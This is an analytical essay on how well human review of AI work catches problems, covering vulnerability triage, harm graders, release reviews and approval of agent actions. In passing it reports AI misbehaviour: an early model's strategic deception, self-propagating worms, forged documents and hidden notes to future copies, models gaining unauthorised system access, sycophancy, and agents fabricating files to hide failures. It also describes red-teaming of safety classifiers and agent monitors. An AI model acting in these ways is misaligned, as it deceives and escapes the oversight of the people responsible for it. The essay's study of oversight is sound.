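Many teams cannot afford five engineers per item, so they let an AI produce the reference answers and have people check a few. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency in Clinical Trial Workflows* (Babaeipour, Charest and Wright, 2026) used this approach to test a tool that extracts facts from clinical trial plans. A person and two language models each prepared a set of answers, and a third language model, GPT-5, chose between them or combined them. Two experts then reviewed 24 random answers and agreed with GPT-5 on all of them. They also split between them the 40 answers GPT-5 was least confident about, and confirmed 35.

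The researchers estimate from this that the reference answers are about as accurate as if two people had prepared them independently by hand. A perfect score on 24 items is much weaker evidence than it sounds. If 10% of all the answers were wrong, a random sample of 24 would still contain no errors about 8% of the time. The earlier rule for tests without a single fault, 3 ÷ n, puts the highest plausible error rate at 12.5%. The exact figure, also at 95% confidence, follows from:

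(1 − error rate)ⁿ = 0.05

For n = 24, this gives an error rate of 11.7%.

| Items checked, all correct | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 24 | 11.7% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

An error rate near 12% in the reference answers would matter here. The best version of the tool scored 87.8% against those answers, and some of the 12.2% shortfall could come from mistakes in the answers instead of the tool. The main comparison, with a general-purpose model that scored 62.6%, is safer because scattered errors in the reference answers are unlikely to have produced a gap of 25 points.

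The calculation also assumes that the experts would have noticed any error. They were checking decisions GPT-5 had already made, and reviewers in that position tend to agree. If they caught only half of the errors, the clean sample would be compatible with an error rate of about 23%. The study did not include a set of answers that two people had prepared independently, so it provides no direct evidence for its comparison.

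Experts reviewed 64 answers and changed five, all among those with the lowest confidence. This suggests that sending uncertain items to people was a sensible use of their time. The experts found no errors in the random sample, but it was too small to show whether the confident answers were any better. Its result is consistent with an error rate as high as 11.7%, close to the 12.5% (5 in 40) found among the low-confidence answers.

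Small samples can also mislead when people validate an AI judge. Banerjee and colleagues tested their judge against two human annotators, both co-authors, on 50 helpfulness comparisons. The judge agreed with one annotator 72% of the time, and the two annotators agreed with each other 80% of the time. The interval around the 72% figure runs from about 58% to 82%, so the judge might be as reliable as a person or considerably worse.

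A team needs to check about 150 randomly chosen items and find no errors to show that fewer than 2% of its reference answers are wrong. If it finds any errors, it needs to check more items. Reviewers should answer each item before they see the AI's version. Items chosen because the AI's confidence was low are also worth checking, but the team has to count them separately because their error rate can't be used to estimate the rate for the other items.

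## Human triage of red-teaming findings

Deleting a bad training example changes the dataset immediately, but a red-teaming finding goes through several steps before it changes the system. A person or a model produces the finding, and a grader, often another model, rates its severity. A triager tries to reproduce it, decides whether it is real and may change the rating. Even a correct verdict has no effect without a fix, so the triager reports the finding to whoever can fix the system. After the fix, somebody should test whether the problem is gone.

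Triagers can change the outcome by dismissing a finding, moving it up or down the queue, or adding context that makes it easier to fix. A team needs a separate measure for each, since people who are good at spotting false reports may be poor judges of severity.

### Measuring what triage changes

Wrong dismissals are easy to overlook because nobody works on a dismissed finding again. To estimate how common they are, a team can take a random sample of dismissed findings, mix in some accepted ones, remove the first verdicts and ratings, and give the set to triagers who haven't seen the findings. Without the accepted ones, the second triagers would soon guess that the first had rejected everything. The second triagers should reproduce each finding where they can, so that their verdicts don't rest on opinion alone.

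Suppose triagers receive 1,000 findings and dismiss 700. A second group does a blind re-review of 100 of the 700 dismissed findings and finds that 6 are real.

estimated lost findings = 700 × 6 ÷ 100 = 42

Because the sample is small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 87. A team that worries mainly about severe flaws should re-review a larger share of the dismissals that the automatic grader rated severe, and estimate the number separately for each severity level.

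If engineers fix 60% of the real findings they receive, the 42 wrong dismissals prevented about 25 fixes, or fewer if someone else reports the same problems later. But triage also spared the engineers about 658 worthless reports.

To measure the effect of re-ranking, the team compares the human ratings with the automatic ones and counts only the differences that changed what engineers fixed or when. Suppose triagers change the ratings of 90 of the 300 accepted findings (30%). The team replays the queue in the order of the automatic ratings, with the same number of fixes per release, and finds that the fixes for 70 of the 90 would have reached users in the same release anyway. Triagers therefore changed the timing of only 20 fixes, just under 7% of the 300.

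The best way to measure the effect of the context a triager adds is to withhold the triager's notes from a random subset of findings. If engineers fix 120 of 150 findings that come with notes and 105 of 150 that come without, the notes raise the share fixed from 70% to 80%. The 95% confidence interval for this gain runs from just above zero to about 20 percentage points.

A fix should count only after a retest shows that the original attack and close variants of it no longer work. A chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the team has to run each prompt many times both before and after the fix. The team should also track whether wrongly dismissed findings eventually get a verified fix, because if another change fixes them, the dismissal only delayed the fix.

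### How often experts confirm what a model finds

The largest public record of this kind of triage concerns flaws in software that AI models found in 2026. In April, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview to look for security flaws. Anthropic also scans open-source software itself and pays six outside security firms to check the results. The firms reproduce each issue, rate its severity and write a report for the maintainers, the people who look after the affected project. Anthropic (2026) publishes the running totals on a dashboard:

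| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates the models produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without outside review | 3,225 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

The firms reviewed 6,376 findings, confirmed 94.2% of them and dismissed 367. If Anthropic had sent them all straight to maintainers, the maintainers would have received one false report for every 16 real ones. Anthropic acknowledges that a firm may have misjudged some findings but gives no error rate. If 6% of the dismissals were wrong, as in the invented example, the firms would have discarded only about 22 real flaws.

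The high confirmation rate could mean the firms defer to the model, as reviewers often do. But the firms have to reproduce each issue, which is harder to fake than an approval, so most of the agreement is probably genuine. If so, dismissing false reports is a small part of what these triagers contribute.

The rate may not hold for the unreviewed candidates. *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports a warning from the security company Echo that the reviewed findings were unlikely to be a random sample. Anthropic prioritizes critical and high-severity findings, so the reviewing firms may have received the most convincing ones. Having the firms review 200 of the remaining candidates, chosen at random, would show whether the rate holds.

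"Confirmed as real" is also broader than it sounds. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), it includes flaws that someone had already reported and those that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Results from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, show how much the definition matters. Its maintainers signed up to receive findings that no person had reviewed, and 45 claimed vulnerabilities arrived at once in November 2026. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, maintainer Daniel Stenberg reports that they judged 5 to be vulnerabilities, 36 to be ordinary bugs, 3 to be not even bugs, and one to be completely wrong. Applying the patch suggested for that last one would have introduced the weakness that the report warned about.

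Thus 91% of the reports identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. The first figure is close to the firms' 94.2%, but the second is more useful to a maintainer with little time. The comparison is rough because curl had recently raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability, and Anthropic had already rated 44 of the 45 reports as low severity.

### Severity ratings

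In Anthropic's May 2026 update, *Project Glasswing*, human triage lowered the severity of about three times as many findings as it rejected. Experts had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. They rejected 165 as false and confirmed 1,094 as high or critical, which leaves 493 real flaws that they rated lower.

Other comparisons give very different rates of agreement. WaveSpeedAI, a company that hosts AI models, quotes an earlier Anthropic report in which experts matched the model's severity rating exactly for 89% of 198 findings and came within one level for 98%. Help Net Security found that the final rating differed from the model's for 14 of 27 published flaws. The model had overstated 13 and understated one, and only one of its eight "critical" ratings was kept. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared ratings for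 flaws that both the model and the maintainers had rated. The model rated 91.5% of these flaws high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%.

The samples differ, and the raters also had different information. The model rated a flaw in the storage software MinIO as critical, an outside firm rated it high, and the maintainers rated it medium because an attacker would already need a powerful credential and could then only read data. These limits are hard to tell from the source code alone. A triager who knows how people use the software can therefore add useful information even when the model is right about the flaw.

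Maintainers' ratings are also an imperfect standard. Maintainers have to do the repairs and may prefer not to call their own software dangerous, so part of the gap could come from them. The ratings also don't measure how much triage changed the order of repairs. To measure that, Anthropic would have to compare the actual patch dates with the dates that the model's own ranking would have produced.

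### When there are too few people to triage or fix

Anthropic calls human review the "rate limiting step". Outside firms had reviewed 1,900 findings by 22 May and 6,376 by 2 November, or about 190 a week between those dates. More than 25,000 candidates still had not gone to a firm or a maintainer. At 190 a week, reviewing 25,000 would take about two and a half years, even if the models found nothing new.

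A long queue makes triage more harmful, because real flaws wait along with false ones. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Those reports came too late to matter, and attackers could also have found the flaws during the wait.

Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes OSS Scanner, which curl joined. The service began in October and sends findings straight to maintainers, without human review. This moves triage to the maintainers. Curl's team spent days on its 45 reports, and Stenberg complains that such reports run to hundreds of lines, whereas a good human reporter starts with a short paragraph explaining the problem. A triager might save maintainers a good deal of time just by writing that paragraph.

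Skipping review also let duplicates through. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports by October. The November dashboard lists only 3,225, and Anthropic says it removed many duplicates of its own findings and some reports it had withdrawn. So probably well over a thousand of the reports were duplicates, though software might have caught many of them as well as a person could.

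Unreviewed findings can still be valuable. Stenberg credits an Anthropic researcher using OSS Scanner with finding one of the worst flaws in curl in a long time. When a serious flaw is reported among dozens of trivial ones, a triager helps most by putting it first.

Fixing flaws is also slow. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, according to Poireault. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls this a "staggering failure" and notes that since September Anthropic's total had grown by nearly 12,000 findings, while the ledger had gained only 15 fixes.

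The count of 217 fixes is probably too low. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, notes that Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 patched flaws, of which only 217 are marked "fixed" in the ledger. Garrity's own September article put the dashboard figure at 421, so maintainers had patched about 208 more flaws by November, not 15. VulnCheck also divides the fixes by all 37,966 candidates, most of which no maintainer has seen. The 629 patches are 12% of the 5,087 findings Anthropic had reported.

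That is still a small share, although many of the reports may be recent. More than half of the entries in the ledger appeared after early September, and Anthropic said in May that severe flaws took two weeks on average to patch. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time.

If maintainers can fix only one reported flaw in eight, finding or confirming more flaws will hardly increase the number of fixes. At that rate, the 42 lost findings in the invented example would mean about five fewer fixes, rather than 25. Triage then matters mainly because it determines which flaws maintainers fix first. When fixing is quick and triage is slow, reviewing only a sample and sending the rest straight to maintainers makes more sense.

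Cornelißen runs a small scanning project that checks every finding before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 reports. Both scanning projects sent an average of about eight reports per open-source project, so the number of reports each received is unlikely to explain the whole difference. But Cornelißen's project may have chosen more responsive maintainers or easier flaws, and its reports may have been older.

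Anthropic could measure the effect of triage directly with maintainers who are willing to receive both kinds of report. It could send a random half of the findings for these maintainers through a security firm and the other half straight to them, then compare fixes, delays and the maintainers' hours. Random assignment would not reduce the total amount of triage, because the firms cannot review every finding.

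### Automatic graders of harmful behaviour

Developers also use models to grade whether another model's answer or action was harmful. Whether an answer is harmful is partly a matter of judgement, unlike whether a crash happens again, so developers usually test these graders by measuring their agreement with human labels.

Overall agreement is misleading when harm is rare. Suppose people judge 20 of 1,000 answers harmful, and a grader flags 10 of those and 10 harmless ones. The grader agrees with them 98% of the time but misses half of the harmful answers. A grader that never flagged anything would also reach 98%. Evaluators should therefore report agreement separately for harmful and harmless answers. People who don't know which labels came from the grader should then decide the disputed cases, since some of the grader's apparent errors will be mistakes by the original reviewers.

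One of Anthropic's arguments for replacing permission prompts in Claude Code with an automated check depends on ratings by a model. For sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety pipeline, the model scored how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Anthropic reports that 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval contained severe harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. It does not report how well the model's scores matched human ones.

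If the grader wrongly added one percentage point to both groups, the true rates would be 5.3% and 1.4%, which would make the automated check look even better. If the grader was harsher on manually approved sessions, the gap could shrink or disappear. Human graders could settle this by judging all sessions that the model rated severe, plus a random sample of the others, without knowing which kind of approval each session used.

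An automatic scan can also cover far more transcripts than people could read. After discovering a security incident during its evaluations, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for more incidents. Software looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The scan found the four incidents already known and no others as severe.

Finding all four is encouraging but proves little about what the scan might have missed. A scan that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also designed the search after finding at least one of them, so it may work best on incidents of the same kind. Reading a random sample of the other transcripts would hardly help, because incidents this rare would almost never appear in it. Planting transcripts of known incidents would be a better test.

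### Showing that a finding changed the system

In their two-week test of Claude Code's classifier, described earlier, Apollo Research and Anthropic followed a set of findings through to a retest. According to Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), Apollo paired each weakness with a recommendation, which Anthropic implemented. The main change gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public.

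Apollo then retested the classifier on attacks that Anthropic never had access to. This matters because a developer can block the exact examples in a report without fixing the underlying weakness. In this test, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed but now missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

The overall fall in the miss rate, from 12% to 7%, also includes the attacks Anthropic had seen. If the classifier had started at 12% on the held-out set too, the new rate there would be:

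12% × 0.5 + 88% × 0.02 = about 8%

The improvement therefore seems to carry over to new attacks. Apollo designed the attacks to expose weaknesses, so neither rate applies to ordinary use. As with planted errors, a retest should also include harmless items to measure false alarms. Anthropic has not published the classifier's false-alarm rates before and after the changes.

The retest measures the combined effect of Apollo's attacks, its advice and Anthropic's engineering. To isolate what human triage adds, a developer could take two copies of the same classifier and improve one using the findings that people ranked highest, and the other using an equal number of findings that an automatic grader ranked highest. Testing both copies on the same held-out attacks and harmless actions would show whether the human ranking led to a better classifier.

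## Human review before release and during use

Before a finished AI system is released, a few reviewers decide whether to ship it and with which safeguards. Once it is in use, many people make smaller decisions, such as whether to let an agent run a command or whether to merge the code it wrote. There are enough of these smaller decisions to compare outcomes statistically, but too few releases to do the same for release reviews. OpenAI shipped five major updates to its model GPT-4o in about a year, and skipping the review for a random two of them would not have shown whether review made a difference. Developers therefore have to trace the effect of release reviews case by case.

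### How to trace the effect of a release review

Tracing requires four records:

1. The planned decision. Before the reviewers start, the person in charge writes down what will happen if they find nothing: which version ships, when, to whom, with which safeguards, and what the public report will say.
2. Each finding, with its date, who made it, and who already knew about the problem.
3. What changed afterwards. This could be the release date, a safeguard, the scope of the release, the wording of a report, or nothing.
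4. Any other cause that could explain the change.

The written plan serves as an estimate of what would have happened without the review, which nobody can observe. Asking people afterwards is a poor substitute, since a manager may sincerely but wrongly believe that the team would have fixed the problem anyway. Suppose a company plans to release a chatbot to everyone on 1 June. On 20 May an outside tester gets it to reveal other users' messages, and the company ships it two weeks late with a new filter. The tester seems to have prevented a leak, but may have added nothing if the company's own security team had already reported the same flaw on 18 May.

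Each review then has one of three results:

- **Nothing found.** The model may be sound, or the reviewers may have missed the fault. A developer can test the reviewers by giving them a version with a fault put in on purpose.
- **Found but not acted on.** The review had no effect on this release, even if the reviewers were right.
- **Found and acted on.** The review changed the outcome only if the change worked and would not have happened without it.

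### Testers' unease about GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the review before release in unusual detail. Automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who chat with each new model before launch, said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users.

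The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

Nobody acted on the testers' finding, but it was vague. The testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI also had no release test for sycophancy. If it had listened to the testers and delayed the launch, it might have found the cause, or found nothing and launched a week later.

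The outcome became visible only because OpenAI overruled its testers and released the update. If OpenAI had held it back, nobody could have been sure that the testers were right, which is the selective labels problem again. One correct warning does not show that the testers are good judges, because testers who object often will sometimes be right. OpenAI does not say how often they had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. A log of all their objections would be more informative.

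OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative. These changes followed from a public failure rather than from the review, and OpenAI might not have made them if the testers had stopped the update.

### Advice against deploying Claude Opus 4

Apollo Research examined an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 and reported more strategic deception than in any other leading model it had studied. The model tried to write self-propagating worms, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo advised against deploying this version, even inside Anthropic. Anthropic published that advice in the system card, the test report released with the model.

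Anthropic released a later version of the model. The published account does not show that Apollo stopped a dangerous release or that Anthropic ignored it. Anthropic does not say whether it meant to release the version Apollo tested, so there is no planned decision to compare with the outcome. Anthropic had also largely seen the same behaviour itself, and attributed most of it to the early version's known tendency to obey harmful instructions from whoever set it up. It would therefore probably have worked on this fault without Apollo, although Apollo's blunt warning may have made the work more urgent.

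How well the repair worked is also uncertain. Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. It judged from similar scenarios of its own that the model now behaved roughly like its other released models. Rerunning the original tests would have given better evidence. Apollo's tests were artificial, since most told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost". Apollo's advice may therefore have been too cautious for ordinary use.

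### Outside reviews that changed a test, a report or a safeguard

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI trained a version of it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to learn what an attacker could achieve. METR and two other reviewers checked the method. OpenAI reports in the model's system card that the reviewers made 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they considered urgent.

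METR (2025) made 17 of the 22. OpenAI says it adopted nine of these, while METR counts eight:

| METR's recommendations | Made | Adopted, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the model's dangerous abilities | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |

The review changed the tests. For example, OpenAI added training data about faulty laboratory procedures and replaced a biology test that had overestimated scores with a corrected version. But these changes could have affected the release only if the model had then crossed OpenAI's danger threshold, and OpenAI concluded that it had not. METR was not asked to judge whether releasing the model was a good idea, and it could recommend only changes that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days.

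METR urged OpenAI to publish clear criteria for that threshold. OpenAI replied that it had set its biology and chemistry thresholds in advance, but it did not share them. It also asked METR to delete a reference to differences between the published paper and an early draft, because it treats drafts as confidential. Outsiders need both the planned decision and the earlier draft to trace what a review changed.

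METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) is a better-documented case. Anthropic had written a report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work or contribute to a catastrophe in other ways. It sent METR the report on 11 February, received a draft review on 25 February, and sent back a revised report on 3 March. METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones, and published its reviews of both versions. METR states that Anthropic made the revisions in response to its comments, so their cause is clear.

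The eight corrections probably had little effect on safety. Six significant objections remained, and METR agreed with the report's main conclusion both before and after the revision. The model had also been public for weeks, and METR says it would have been less confident without that record of use. A review this late can improve only future decisions. For instance, METR recommended that Anthropic extend its monitoring of Claude Code from 10% to nearly 100%, and this change would matter more than any of the corrections.

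METR also reviewed Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 could not automate research, with a similar result. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher, and reported that none believed it could. METR learned that one of the 16 had never directly answered. It dropped this objection and one about a missing word because it expected Anthropic to correct the text (METR, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026). It kept its objection to the survey itself, whose lowest available answer was a chance of less than 50%. METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion only because of other evidence.

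In both reviews, Anthropic mostly dealt with objections it could answer by rewriting a passage, while objections that called for new experiments remained. A company cannot run many experiments in the six days between a draft review and a revised report, so reviews might achieve more if they started earlier.

The clearest change to a safeguard came from Apollo's attacks on the Claude Code classifier, because Apollo retested it afterwards. The effect of a test at OpenAI is harder to trace. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents for misbehaviour, and found several new weaknesses. If OpenAI has since tightened its monitoring, the test may well be the reason, but an incident involving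 OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, about which METR's president testified to the US Senate in September, could have led to closer monitoring by itself.

A finding can also remain useful after the release it was made for. OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra with jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) found in earlier rounds of testing. If a later version fails such a test and OpenAI fixes the problem, part of the credit belongs to whoever found the jailbreak.

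### Effects before the reviewers begin

Preparing for a review can uncover problems before anyone reviews the material. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that in August, while gathering material for METR, the company found another set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident.

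METR's reviewers had found nothing at that point, but the request for transcripts led to the discovery, a warning to those affected and a much wider search. A log of the reviewers' findings would miss these effects, so a tracing log should start when the developer agrees to the review.

The same incidents show why the log needs dates. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced changes to Anthropic's practices on 31 August, while the company was still planning METR's independent review. If METR later recommended some of the same changes, they would not count as effects of its review.

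### Why published cases cannot give a success rate

Developers have had a say in which outside reviews the public sees. The contract terms in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) require evaluators to get written approval before publishing, and OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and accuracy. Anthropic could veto METR's reviews of its reports, including Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. It did not redact that review, and METR kept all its conclusions. But no one can tell from the published reviews how many others stayed private because of a veto or the prospect of one.

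Published cases could make review look more effective than it is, because developers have little reason to publicise warnings they ignored. They could also make it look less effective, because if a developer abandons a model because of a warning, there may be no release and no system card to record it.

External evaluators' access is improving. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that a METR team now has access similar to an employee's and will publish its results. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had crossed an early warning threshold, though it agreed that catastrophic risk was low. METR published this finding on 5 November, too late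 to affect how Anthropic handled those models in the summer.

Developers could give a fairer picture without revealing secrets by announcing each review when it begins and publishing yearly totals for the three results.

### Comparing flagged sessions of Claude Code

Small approvals during use are easier to count. In the comparison mentioned earlier of flagged Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the automatically checked ones. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 7 was damage like deleting rows from a live company database.

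Manual approval therefore looks 2.6 times as risky as using the classifier. This result is consistent with the experiment in which testers approved most of the dangerous commands, but on its own it is weak evidence that the classifier caused the difference.

One problem is that both percentages are shares of flagged sessions. Suppose serious harm is equally common with both kinds of approval, but the safety systems flag more harmless sessions when the classifier is on, perhaps because those sessions run longer. These invented numbers would produce Anthropic's result:

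| | Manual approval | Automated check |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 2,625 |
| Flagged sessions with serious harm | 63 | 63 |
| Share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

The bias could also be in the opposite direction. Anthropic could settle this by publishing how many sessions there were, and how many were flagged, for each kind of approval. Readers could then also calculate a confidence interval, which they can't do from the two percentages alone. The sessions came only from accounts that let Anthropic use their data, so the result may not apply to companies that refuse.

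Users also chose how to approve actions. The classifier did not become the default until August, and Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Those who follow this advice do their riskiest work with manual approval. Suppose serious harm occurs in 12% of flagged sessions that involve live systems and 1% of the others, whoever approves the actions. If live systems make up 48% of the manual sessions and 13% of the automatic ones, then:

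manual: 0.48 × 12% + 0.52 × 1% = 6.3%

automatic: 0.13 × 12% + 0.87 × 1% = 2.4%

In this example, the whole gap appears even though the kind of approval makes no difference. Anthropic reports that the gap held at every severity level it tested. That counts somewhat against this explanation, because minor harm does not require access to a live system. But people who chose the classifier early may also have differed in skill or in how clearly they wrote their instructions.

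"Manual approval" is also a loose description, because many users had rules that let almost any command run without a prompt. Some of the harmful actions in these sessions may therefore never have reached a person. The comparison fairly represents manual mode as people use it, but it understates how well they could catch harmful actions by reading every command.

Finally, the model that graded the sessions may have made different errors in each group. For instance, manual sessions contain the user's approvals. If the grader sometimes classified an approval as a request for the action, it would have undercounted harm in those sessions, and the true gap would be wider than the measured one.

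A better comparison would randomise the default setting for new users and let them change it. Then:

effect of switching to the classifier = difference in harm between the groups ÷ difference in the share using the classifier

Suppose 80% of one group and 30% of the other use the classifier, and serious harm occurs in 6 of every 10,000 sessions in the first group and 10 in the second. Switching to the classifier then prevents 4 ÷ 0.5 = 8 cases per 10,000 sessions among people who go along with the default. The default changed on 14 August for individual and team plans, while large companies still had to opt in, so Anthropic could run a rougher version of this test by comparing how harm changed in each group.

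Even if run perfectly, this test would only compare a person with a classifier. To measure the effect of approval against having no check at all, Anthropic would need similar sessions with prompts switched off.

### What a user may know that the classifier does not

An earlier test gives a reason to keep some human approvals. In March 2026 Anthropic tried the classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The employee had refused each action, or somebody had flagged it later. The classifier missed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true rate could be from 9% to 30%.

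These cases don't show how often employees catch such actions, since some were chosen because an employee had refused them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to let Claude overwrite the project's history.

Because the user knows what a request meant and the classifier has to infer it, asking the user about intent should be a better use of their attention than asking whether a command is technically safe. The classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees, so users might tolerate a few more questions. Anthropic writes that the classifier should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

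### Human review of AI-written code

Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers oversee agents in at least four ways. They may set limits beforehand, plan the work with the agent, watch it as it runs, and review the code before merging it. An experiment that removed only the final review would measure what that review adds to the other three. A team that gives its agents a task and doesn't monitor them while they work might depend on the final review much more.

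Human reviewers object to some code that passes automatic tests. In 2025 METR gave an agent a small set of real programming tasks. The agent's code often passed every test but very rarely passed manual review. A later study similarly found that maintainers would reject many solutions that passed a benchmark's tests. Review therefore does more than repeat the tests, unless the reviewer only checks that they passed. But an objection doesn't always prevent a defect, since a reviewer may reject working code because it is hard to maintain. Agents have also improved a great deal since early 2025.

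A count of merged changes cannot separate faster work from reviewers letting more through. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite a study in which organisations using an agent from Cursor merged 26% more changes than others, and both factors could have contributed to that increase.

*The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation on Software Quality* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2014) examined whether review was linked to defects in code written by people for the open-source projects Qt, VTK and ITK. It estimated that parts of the software where few changes had been reviewed had up to two more defects after release, and those with little participation in reviews had up to five more.

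The link between code review and post-release defects did not replicate reliably. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020) reanalysed the Qt data and applied the same method to Google Chrome. The estimated effect of review varied greatly with the other variables in the model, and models without review measures predicted defects as well or better. Earlier defects, the size of the component and who had written it mattered more than review.

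Code review may still be useful despite these results. Neither study assigned reviews at random, so teams may have reviewed their most fragile code most closely, which would hide a benefit. But a company cannot cite the share of its code that people have reviewed as proof that review prevents defects, especially in code written by agents, which neither study covered.

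## Why review becomes routine approval, and what has been tried

A measurement can show that a review step changes very little without showing what to repair. Rest will not help a clerk who cannot see a fault, and a better screen will not help one who sees it but gets into trouble for rejecting items. The possible causes lie at different steps between a faulty item and a working fix, and each has its own test.

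### Faults the reviewer cannot see

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to propose 200,000 refunds a year, and clerks must approve each one. The shop plants 200 wrong refunds, and the clerks catch 40 of them (20%). They see the customer's message and the amount but not the order history, which might show that the shop has already refunded the item.

To find out whether the screen is to blame, the shop plants two more sets of 200 similar errors and changes what the clerks have to work with:

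| Conditions | Catch rate |
|---|---|
| Usual screen and workload | 20% |
| Usual screen, no time limit, and a warning that errors are present | 24% |
| The same, plus the order history | 80% |

The extra time and the warning made no clear difference, but the order history more than tripled the catch rate, so these clerks mainly lack information. If the second figure had been 75%, the errors would have been visible all along, and the shop should have looked at workload and attention instead.

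AI agents make this problem worse because they produce so much to review. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write that an overseer would have to follow the agent's reasoning, choice of tools, changes of plan and exchanges with other software, some of which may disappear before anyone reads it. Most people rely on a summary, which can be false. The paper cites research in which agents that could not do a task hid the failure, for instance by fabricating files. It also draws on interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, although a reviewer who reads only the plan cannot catch a departure from it.

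### Attention and skill

Reviewers also miss visible faults because they have too many items to check. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

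To test for fading attention, an organisation can plant errors at random points in a shift and compare the share caught early with the share caught late. A fall could also come from the low-prevalence effect, so it helps to give a random half of the reviewers a break. If they then catch more errors than those who kept working, tiredness probably contributed to the fall.

Review times are easier to collect, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. This pattern is a reason to run a test, but it does not prove that reviewers are missing more. In Cymek (2024), *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, people searched images for rare targets for about an hour. Their average time per image fell from 8.8 to 6.9 seconds, but they did not find significantly fewer targets. They may simply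 have become quicker at the task, although a study with 60 participants could have missed a modest decline.

Loss of skill is a slower process. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that agents are designed around the software's process. A typical agent interrupts its user with one approval request after another, and the user has to judge each without having done the work that would make judging easy.

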